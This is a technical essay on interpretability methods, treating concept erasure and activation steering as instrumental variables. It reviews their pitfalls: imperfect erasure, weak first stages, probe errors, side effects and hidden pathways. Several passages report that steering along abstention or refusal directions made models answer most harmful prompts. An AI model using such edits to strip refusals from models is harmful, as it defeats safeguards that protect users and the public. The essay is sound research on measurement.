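Erasure relies on the assumption that if a model uses a property, removing it should make the model worse at tasks that need the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) made this a standard test, using INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction it relies on, and repeats. Each round may also remove something else. *LEACE* (2023) reports that applying INLP at several layers of a transformer reduces the output to gibberish, and Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, also find that INLP introduces random modifications. A drop in performance after INLP is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the property.

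LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change to a model's activations, in average squared distance, after which no linear predictor of the concept can do better than a constant guess. If the concept divides inputs into groups, LEACE gives every group the same average activation.

A representation can have the same average with and without a concept and still contain information about it. Suppose one coordinate is 0 when the concept is absent and either −1 or +1, equally often, when it is present. Both averages are 0, so linear erasure leaves the coordinate unchanged, yet its absolute value shows exactly when the concept is present. Later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and could compute something like this absolute value.

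Even the linear guarantee can fail on new data. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) trained fresh linear probes after each edit. LEACE lowered the probes' balanced accuracy from 0.893 to 0.663, averaged over three models and seven traits such as sycophancy. This is still well above chance (0.5), perhaps because each eraser had only 120 training examples. A softer filter that shrinks directions without deleting them left accuracy at 0.893, since a new probe can compensate with larger weights.

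The model may also restore what the edit removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measured quantity, and a new linear probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.903 to about zero. After one more attention step, the quantity was nearly as easy to read as without the edit. The model wasn't a language model, and the study doesn't settle whether it recomputed the old representation or formed a different one. *Amnesic Probing* found something similar for parts of speech in a language model. In one version of the test, removing part-of-speech information at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes at later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. In these cases, the first stage would look strong when measured at the edited layer but weak when measured at a later one.

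An output that no longer detects a feature is no better as evidence that the feature was removed. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to suppress a feature in their output, until the output detected it no better than chance (an AUC of 0.505). Restoring one number, the output's bias, raised the AUC to 0.815. The networks represented this feature and a second one in opposite directions along the same axis, so no linear edit could remove the first and keep the second. In a matched comparison, LEACE removed the first feature but more than doubled the error on the second.

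With the density-matching method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the edit keeps fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure means discarding more of the activation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most information that a perfect erasure can preserve. If every activation belongs to exactly one concept value, as the paper assumes, the only unavoidable loss is the information in the concept itself, which is one bit for an evenly split yes-or-no concept. In controlled tests, however, existing methods either left much of the concept in place or destroyed everything else. The bound also counts information that any decoder could recover, whereas a causal test requires the remaining information to stay in a form that the model's later layers can use.

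Even if erasure were perfect, it would be unclear what it means for a concept to have "no value". Every English noun in a sentence is singular or plural, so no input produces the activation that an ideal removal of number should produce. Canby and colleagues suspect that this is why removal edits have low completeness. INLP scores 0.33 with the same classifiers that give AlterRep 1.00. Their probes were never trained on a noun without number, so nothing in their training would lead them to output 50/50.

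Erasure is difficult to use as an instrument here because X takes two values and erasure sets it to neither. Lowering a probe's confidence in "plural" from 95% to 50% isn't obviously half a change from plural to singular. The problem is probably less serious for concepts that can naturally be absent, such as danger in a request that mentions nothing dangerous. For concepts that always have a value, a counterfactual edit makes the first stage much easier to interpret.

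### Weak and uneven first stages

A steering vector that works on average may have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, according to earlier work cited in Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Using 36 datasets of two-choice questions, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences used to compute the vector pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative examples were well separated along it. A developer can check both properties before steering.

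However, these results are about behaviour, and a backwards change in behaviour can have several causes. The edit may have lowered the concept value on that input, which would violate monotonicity, or it may have raised the value as intended while a side effect pushed the behaviour the other way. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the concept separately. Zhou and colleagues found a pattern that looks more like a side effect. At layer 10 of Llama-2-13B, steering vectors from examples of opposite sentence structures often pushed the model towards the same structure. From layer 15 onwards they pushed in opposite directions, as they should.

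Zolfaghari's steering experiment shows that an edit reveals little when it is too strong. She added the "dishonest" direction to each model trained on correct answers, at strengths of −2, −1, 1 and 2 times the average length of its activations, and counted wrong answers to 60 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was 53% without steering, 80% at strength 1 (towards dishonesty) and 78% at strength −1 (towards honesty). The error rate did not rise steadily from −2 to 2 in any of the seven runs. In the outputs she inspected, the steered models frequently repeated single tokens dozens of times, and automatic scoring means little for such text. She rightly draws no causal conclusion, since errors that rise in both directions suggest general damage. The experiment gives almost no evidence about whether a smaller change in the concept would matter.

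Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation of why the same direction works on one input and fails on another. They measure the total probability q that a model gives to next tokens associated with a concept, such as "cannot" for refusal. For a small step along a direction, calculus gives

change in q ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the step changes the model's scores for possible next tokens, whether or not they belong to the concept. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability the model already gives the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.1 when q is 1%, so a step has less effect on a concept the model is unlikely to express. Alignment is the correlation between the change in a token's score and whether the token belongs to the concept, and it can be negative.

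In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness cut it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The directions that most promoted a concept also varied greatly between contexts. In one example, a model reads that box A is blue and box B is green, then has to name box A's colour. A step along the "green" direction had over three times the capacity at the final word that it had at earlier words. But its alignment at the final word was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", where the predicted effect was 3.2 times as large.

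The outcome here is a probability over output tokens, so the product describes a reduced form for small edits rather than a first stage. The product is still useful for diagnosis. With low capacity, a probe at the edited layer detects the full change, but the rest of the model hardly changes. With low responsiveness, the edit may have moved the concept, but the behaviour could change only slightly. A developer who sees no extra refusals on such a prompt shouldn't conclude that her first stage failed.

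If exclusion holds and the effect is linear within each prompt, the ratio weights each prompt's effect by its first stage, so prompts where steering moves the concept more count for more. Suppose steering moves the concept by 0.8 on half the prompts, where the concept's effect on refusal is 0.2, and by 0.2 on the other half, where the effect is 0.7. The ratio is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.30, although the average effect is 0.45. Reporting the first stage separately for different kinds of prompt would reveal this uneven weighting. A first stage that is weak on every prompt causes a separate problem, because dividing by it magnifies any direct effect of steering on refusal.

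### Errors in the probe's reading

Probes make mistakes, and no published study seems to have worked out what those mistakes do to the ratio for an edited model. The algebra is short. Let s be the probability that the probe reads "harmful" when the model does represent the request as harmful, and f the probability that it reads "harmful" when the model doesn't. Then

measured share = f + (s − f) × true share

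If s and f are the same with and without steering, f cancels from the difference, and the measured first stage is (s − f) times the true one. The reduced form doesn't involve the probe, so dividing it by this smaller first stage makes the ratio too large by a factor of 1/(s − f).

In the running example, if s = 0.90 and f = 0.10, the measured first stage of 0.50 corresponds to a true one of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, and the concept's effect is 0.30/0.625 = 0.48 instead of 0.60. Errors in a yes-or-no reading therefore exaggerate the effect, even though noise in a treatment usually biases a simple regression towards zero. If the developer uses a continuous score instead, errors that average out equally in both conditions don't bias the ratio.

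The size of the problem depends heavily on the probe. In Canby and colleagues' preprint, the final-layer probe for the subject's number was 99.4% accurate, and the one for the other noun's number was 88.4% accurate. If errors are equally common in both directions, the first probe would inflate a ratio by about 1% and the second by about 30%. These estimates are rough because accuracy compares the probe's output with the text's true label, so a probe that correctly detects an error in the model's representation counts as wrong.

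The assumption that s and f stay constant is doubtful, because researchers train probes on unedited activations and steering may change how often the probes err. If steering pushes an extra 10% of runs over the probe's threshold without affecting the concept, a true first stage of 0.50 is measured as 0.60, and the ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.50. In the worst case, steering doesn't change the concept at all and something else causes all of the extra refusals, yet the measured first stage is 0.50 and the ratio is 0.60.

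No labelled examples exist for steered activations, so the developer can't measure s and f on them directly. She can patch in activations from other prompts whose labels she knows and see how well the later probe recovers those labels, which at least tests the probe on edited runs. If she is confident that s − f is the same in both conditions and lies between 0.7 and 1, and if steering has no direct effect, she can also report that the measured ratio of 0.60 is consistent with effects from 0.42 to 0.60.

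## Side effects on other concepts and on the answer format

The range from 0.42 to 0.60 assumes that steering has no direct effect on refusal, and most edits probably have one. An edit can move something else that the model uses on ordinary prompts, such as a neighbouring concept, or it can set off a hidden pathway, a computation that ordinary prompts never trigger. Side effects on things the model ordinarily uses are easier to find, because researchers can often name what moved and measure it. In the refusal experiment, the intended route and three ways around it look like this:

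- Intended: steering → represented harmfulness → refusal
- Output tokens: steering → higher scores for words such as "Sorry" → refusal
- Correlated concept: steering → another concept, such as doubt about the answer → refusal
- Competence: steering → worse text in general → more or fewer responses that count as refusals

A single vector can take all four routes at once, and selectivity scores bear only on the correlated-concept route.

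### Side effect or consequence?

A change in a second concept doesn't always violate exclusion. The same problem arises in Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments, for example to learn whether body weight causes a disease. One variant often influences several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies* (Hemani, Bowden and Davey Smith, 2018) distinguishes two forms. In vertical pleiotropy, the variant changes one trait, which then changes another. This is harmless because it is the effect the method measures. In horizontal pleiotropy, the variant affects the outcome through a path that doesn't pass through the trait under study, which violates exclusion.

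No published study seems to have carried this distinction over to steering, but the translation is simple. Suppose that representing a request as harmful makes the model ready to decline, and that this readiness produces the refusal:

steering → harmfulness → readiness to decline → refusal

In a made-up example, steering raises harmfulness by 0.50, each unit of harmfulness raises readiness by 0.80, and each unit of readiness raises refusals by 0.75. Readiness therefore rises by 0.40 and refusals by 0.30. Dividing the rise in refusals by the rise in harmfulness gives 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, the true effect of harmfulness on refusal (0.80 × 0.75). Exclusion holds because steering changes readiness only through harmfulness.

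Now suppose that harmfulness has no effect on readiness, but the steering vector includes a component that directly raises readiness by 0.40 as a side effect. Refusals again rise by 0.30 and the ratio is again 0.60, although the true effect of harmfulness is zero.

All three measured changes are the same in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell the cases apart by training a probe for readiness. Hemani and colleagues describe a similar limit in genetics, where nobody can prove that pleiotropy is vertical from one variant and summary data on two traits. But the developer can also patch the harmfulness reading back to its unsteered value after steering and check whether readiness still rises. If it does, at least part of the rise bypassed harmfulness, provided the patch has no side effects of its own. She can also read readiness at the edited layer, where any change comes from the added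 vector alone and not from the model's response to it.

Two directions from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* illustrate the difference. Zhao, Huang and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt. Steering along either one made models refuse harmless instructions. The researchers then appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

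Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on how the developer defines the concept X. The harmfulness direction appears to produce refusals by changing the model's judgement of harmfulness, while the refusal direction appears to produce them without changing that judgement. The refusal direction would therefore be a bad instrument for harmfulness. But if the developer defines X as "the model is set to decline", the same edit, with the same data, produces refusals through X, and this route no longer violates exclusion.

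Here the definition of the variable affects whether the main assumption holds, not just the size of the effect as in the cholesterol example. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that when a manipulation is ambiguous, researchers can report the full range of effects or "can't tell". They warn against giving one answer without saying that others are possible, which is what researchers do when they report a single ratio without stating the definition.

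### Pushing particular tokens

The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm is weaker than it looks, because "No" meant "harmless" in the test but is also a natural way to refuse. If the direction makes such words more likely, the model would keep answering "No" even if its judgement had changed. A reader raised a related concern under the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the authors replied that the direction may work in a fairly shallow way, by eliciting refusal tokens directly. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because the same steering produced refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, which a fixed preference for refusal words can't explain. Repeating the test with the answers swapped, so that "No" meant "harmful", would help to separate an effect on the model's judgement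 from an effect on its choice of words.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made swaps of this kind in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviour in social settings and labels it taboo, normal or expected. They built steering vectors from prompts in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they reassigned the letters on new test items, keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed. If a vector is meant to push the model towards "expected" and A now stands for expected, an effect on the meaning should favour A, while a learned preference for the old letter should favour C.

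The table shows how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the target option relative to the option it should move the model away from. The values are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| A / B / C stand for | Effect following the old letters | Effect following the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
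| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Both explanations predict the same result under the original labels, so the large effect there (4.63) can't tell us which is right. Under every other assignment of labels, the effect followed the old letters more than the meaning, and in two cases steering pushed the model away from the intended meaning.

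Gao and colleagues don't separate the effect of the letters from the effect of their meanings, but we can do so roughly if we assume that steering adds a fixed amount to the score of each letter and a fixed amount to the score of each meaning, whatever the assignment. Averaging over all six assignments then cancels the letter amounts in the right-hand column, leaving 1.0, and the meaning amounts in the middle column, leaving 3.6. These sum to 4.6, almost exactly the effect under the original labels, so the assumption fits these averages well. By this estimate, nearly four fifths of the apparent effect on social judgement was a preference for certain letters. A developer who attributed the whole effect to the concept would overstate the concept's effect by a factor of about 4.5, even if the concept caused all of the remainder.

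Describing the effect as a push towards a letter is slightly too narrow. When Gao and colleagues replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, the effect weakened but still favoured the identifier with the same index, so a push towards C became a push towards Z or 3. The effect depended more on this index than on the row in which the option appeared.

They also identified which part of the steering vector produced most of the index effect. For a sample of training prompts, they calculated which small changes in the activation would most raise one option's score over another's, and summarised these changes in a handful of directions. The part of the vector along those directions had only 15.4% of its squared norm (about 39% of its length), but on its own it kept 96.3% of the index effect. The rest of the vector kept 1.0%. Token preferences can therefore account for nearly all of a vector's measured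 effect even when they make up a small part of the vector.

Deleting the small component did not make the vector follow the meaning better. Extracting the vector at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, reduced the index effect from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. That seems a sensible precaution, though it doesn't show that the new vector represents the intended concept.

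The problem isn't universal. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the index when the researchers varied identifiers and row order together. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the pooled effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments. A developer therefore has to run the test on her own model and task, which takes little extra work because the test needs no new vector.

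Free-text answers avoid the preference for letters, but they can lead to a different conclusion about the same vector. Gao and colleagues compared multiple-choice scores with open-ended responses for published Llama-2 vectors. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not detectably increase open-ended refusals. The sycophancy vector did the reverse. The developer in the running example counts refusals in free text, so the more relevant danger is a vector that promotes stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

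### Moving a neighbouring concept

A model may decline a request because answering would be unsafe, or because it can't answer reliably. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call these refusal and abstention, and study whether editing one affects the other. They built an abstention direction from only harmless material: questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. They built the refusal direction from the difference between harmful and benign prompts.

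Steering towards abstention and steering towards refusal produced different answers. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama-3.1-8B steered towards abstention answered that there was no record of such a person. When steered equally hard towards refusal, it answered that it couldn't provide information on that.

Steering away from abstention nonetheless made the models answer most harmful requests. On 100 harmful prompts, the unedited models answered at most 5%, and the steered models answered between 72% and 100%. Steering along a random direction of the same strength kept the rate below 10%. If this edit were used as an instrument for "the model thinks it can't answer reliably", it would also have a very large effect on whether the model refuses harmful requests.

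Perhaps the two directions simply overlap. To test this, Lim and colleagues removed from each direction its projection onto the other. With both directions at length one, and c for the product of the two (their cosine similarity), the abstention direction becomes

v_abs − c × v_ref

They then rescaled the result to length one and steered with it at the original strength. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model answered.

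| Model | Away from abstention | Same, refusal part removed | Away from refusal | Same, abstention part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

In the Gemma row, 0.42 is the effect of a new, stronger edit along the direction that remains after the overlap is removed. Lim and colleagues explicitly reject reading it as the share of the original effect that comes from abstention proper, with the other 0.58 coming from the overlap, because the vector is rescaled. Removing the overlap shortens the vector to √(1 − c²) of its length. In Gemma, c is 0.68, so the remainder has a length of 0.73, and restoring it to 1 pushes the model about 36% harder in that direction than the original edit did. Even without the rescaling, the parts wouldn't have to add up to the whole effect,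 since a second push changes nothing once the model has stopped refusing.

The experiment shows that an edit can have no component along the refusal direction at the edited layer and still break refusal. Later layers may turn the edit into a change in refusal, or the single direction may have missed part of how the model represents refusal. The overlap between the two directions is also a poor guide to the size of the problem. Their cosine similarity is nearly the same in Gemma-2-9B (0.30) and Tulu-3-DPO (0.32), a differently trained relative of Llama-3.1-8B, but removing the projection lowered the share of harmful prompts answered by 46 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 12 in Tulu-3-DPO.

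Whether a change counts as a side effect also depends on how the concept is defined. Steering towards abstention also made the models withhold answers to casual openers such as "Hey man, what's up?", where abstaining makes no sense, at rates of 64% to 90%, up from 8% to 14%. Lim and colleagues therefore leave open whether the direction is specific to abstention or controls withholding in general. The change in refusals is part of the concept's effect if the concept is withholding in general, but very probably a side effect if the concept is lack of knowledge.

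An edit may disturb behaviours other than refusal. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours ranged from concision and thoroughness to coding habits and the detection of harmful intent. In each model, between 47 and 52 of them had a vector that reliably changed the intended behaviour. The researchers applied each of these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a separate language model scored every response for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

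Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Many of these effects shared a pattern, with a single axis from terse to elaborate answers accounting for about 64% of the variation. How much the model elaborates is therefore a sensible first check after steering, but it isn't enough, because about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this axis.

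Side effects were also often asymmetric. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of overlap between two vectors can predict this asymmetry, because overlap is the same in both directions. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the actual effect on refusal, so a low value doesn't show that a vector is safe.

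Ong and colleagues did better by modelling what happens between the edit and the answer. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model, they learned a linear map M from activations at the edited layer to activations a few layers later, and a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering along v is

predicted side effect = (Mv)·r

For a newly steered behaviour, the rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Measurements repeated on other prompts had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.91 with the originals, so the forecasts left most of the predictable pattern unexplained. The sign of a side effect was easier to forecast. Among the 10% of side effects forecast to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing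 the more common sign.

The sign is useful in an instrumental-variables analysis because it indicates whether a suspected side effect makes the ratio too large or too small. These forecasts don't give the size of the direct effect, which has to be estimated by other methods. They also don't separate side effects from consequences of the intended change. Ong and colleagues count every change in another behaviour as a side effect, but an answer may disclose more uncertainty because it is more thorough.

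### Making the model worse

An edit can also reduce the quality of everything the model writes. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses were coherent at a steering strength of 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. The study counts responses that are both harmful and coherent. Weak steering produced only one such response because it hardly changed the behaviour, whereas a low count at high strength reflects incoherent text.

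The direction of the bias depends on how the researcher scores garbled text. In the running example, suppose that steering garbles a random 10% of runs and otherwise works only through the concept. If garbled text counts as no refusal, the steered refusal rate falls from 0.60 to 0.54, and the ratio from 0.60 to 0.48. If the outcome is instead "gives no usable answer", garbled text counts toward the rate, which rises to 0.64, and the ratio rises to 0.68.

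Dropping the garbled runs solves this only if garbling is unrelated to the prompt. If steering mostly garbles answers to dangerous prompts, the remaining steered runs contain fewer of those prompts than the unsteered runs do, and the coin toss no longer makes the groups comparable. The developer can run each prompt with and without steering, then drop from both groups any prompt whose steered answer is garbled. The estimate then applies only to the remaining prompts. Lim and colleagues keep invalid outputs in the denominator and count them as failures, which retains every prompt but leaves the competence effect in the result.

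A standard knowledge test may miss the damage steering does. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), steering Qwen2.5-7B towards strong personas made its text incoherent but barely changed its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. But in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards an "educational" style cut its MMLU accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. The damage also depends on the trait being steered towards. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method largely preserved Llama-3.3-70B's capability when steering it towards compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering it towards honesty. The method corrects text on the dishonest side of a boundary, and in this model neutral text was also on that side.

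*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models for language quality, capabilities and safety. Stronger steering generally expressed the target concept more clearly but caused more collateral damage. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also had larger side effects.

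Increasing the steering strength usually increases the first stage π, but it also increases the direct effect γ, so the error γ/π shrinks only while π grows proportionally faster. Weak edits can have side effects too. Yang and colleagues found that some weak edits improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains. General damage wouldn't depend on the vector's sign in this way, so the vectors had probably changed other concepts as well.

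## Unnatural internal states and hidden pathways

An edit can also put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and a normally idle computation may then cause the behaviour. Shifts in other concepts, answer format or general competence, by contrast, run through computations that the model also performs on ordinary prompts. Suppose a neuron stays at zero on every real request, harmful or not, and becomes active only when the steering vector pushes the activation past a threshold. If that neuron promotes refusal, steering raises refusals without going through represented harmfulness, and exclusion fails.

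Such a hidden pathway is harder to notice than an ordinary side effect, because probes for neighbouring concepts may detect nothing and the model gives the answer the researcher predicted.

### A direction that is normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrated the problem in a network small enough to check by hand. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

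output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the network just returns x. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Only the third does any work.

Patching the value from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch leaves the third unit unchanged. It takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and writes it into the dormant one. Judging by the output alone, however, this direction would appear to be where the network stores its input.

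Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The model reads, for example, that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed over some milk, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. It does this using the position of the repeated name. They searched for this position information in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which applies gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best produces a chosen answer.

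Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. Patching only along the part of it that can affect the layer's output removed 13.5%, and patching the entire layer made the preference 8% stronger. By contrast, patching along a direction found the same way in the running sum between layers removed 140.7%, and still removed 127.5% without the direction's disconnected part.

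They expect such directions to be common because the last step of this MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, which leaves at least three quarters of the input dimensions disconnected from the output. They found a suitable direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion", because they think it simply reflects how networks spread information over many units. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for a direction in the running sum, and they interpret the 4% as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing almost half of the preference is a lot for one component, since three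 such components would flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues also apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which clearly produces the output. Its connected part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction seems to fail. But the 1.8 depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Rescaled to length one, as in the original procedure, it moves the output to 5. The suspicious direction then passes too, because the output depends on only one direction in this network and both connected parts lie along it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions.

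What happens when a prompt changes the variable matters more for an instrument than what the phenomenon is called. Patching the whole MLP layer inserts the activation that the other prompt actually produces, and this barely affects the answer. Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the layer contains two signals about name position that normally cancel. Even if it does, the subspace patch changes one signal without the other, so its effect is not the effect of name position.

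Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalize this comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole, to a first approximation. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 moves the output by +4, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 moves it by −4, and the third unit moves it by +4, for a total of 4. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

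The usual training objective for DAS rewards ever larger effects, so it selects parts of this kind. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the input, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Developers who learn a steering or patching direction by optimisation should also report the effect of patching the whole activation. Even a learned effect of the right size doesn't prove that the direction acts through the pathway the model normally uses, because an optimiser can also match a target through a dormant direction.

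### Leaving the natural region

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) begins with a geometric argument that edits can produce internal states that natural inputs don't. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of the first into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the disc extends. The paper proves that, if a researcher tries enough pairs, patching coordinates will leave the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

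In measurements of three methods, the edited activations lay further from the natural ones than natural activations lie from each other. The methods were adding the difference between two group averages, replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder (a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features), and a variant of DAS. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering with vectors built from group averages almost surely moves activations to values that no prompt would produce.

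If an unnatural state were enough to disqualify an edit, hardly any steering experiment would survive. But some divergence is harmless. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and nothing downstream changes. All vectors with this property form the null space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything that happens after the edit. If ψ stands for the rest of the model and X for a set of activations, v is in the behavioural null space when ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. Such a vector is harmless for claims about the output, though it may still mislead someone who studies the layers in between.

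Divergence is "pernicious", in their term, when it activates a hidden pathway. They give an example with four inputs, in which one unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 in all four states. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5, and that increase alone makes the network answer "A".

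Steering also turns the second class B state into an "A", but through a different unit, one that real class A states use. The same steering vector therefore works through a hidden pathway in one case and a normal pathway in the other, and the outputs don't show which pathway was used. Exclusion can fail on some prompts and hold on others within a single experiment.

A hidden effect may also go unnoticed until the context changes, so an edit that seems to have no side effects on one set of prompts can have them on another. In an extension of the example, the edited network keeps outputting "A" until a context value passes 0.75, and then switches to a third class. Without the edit, that value would have to reach 1.

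Grant and colleagues reduce the divergence by adding a term to the DAS objective that pulls edited activations towards averages of natural ones with the intended values. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without lowering accuracy. They say this lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, and they leave open how to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

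### Planting pathways with a switch

The obstacle is that nobody knows, for a real model, which successful edits worked through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by building hidden pathways into pretrained models and keeping a switch for them. Each planted unit reads the activation x at a layer after the edit and computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

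Here u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts and does not affect the model's decisions on them. When an edit pushes u·x above b, the unit switches on and changes the scores of the possible answers.

Each configuration contains 24 such units. Half read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so that an edit can trigger them by overshooting. The other half read directions with very little natural variation. The gain is fairly strong: exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation moves the log-odds by about 3. The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the signal goes:

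- Silent: new units that write straight to the answer scores.
- Hijack: extra input to one existing neuron.
- Distributed: the same input spread over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: input spread over 128 neurons, each of which stays within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen tested subject-verb agreement and pronoun choice ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he"). They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The interventions included full patches, differences of averages at various strengths, and several forms of DAS.

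They compared the result of every intervention with the pathways on and off. An edit is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer with the pathways on, but the answer flips when they are off. An intervention is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin between the two answers.

### Testing downstream of the edit

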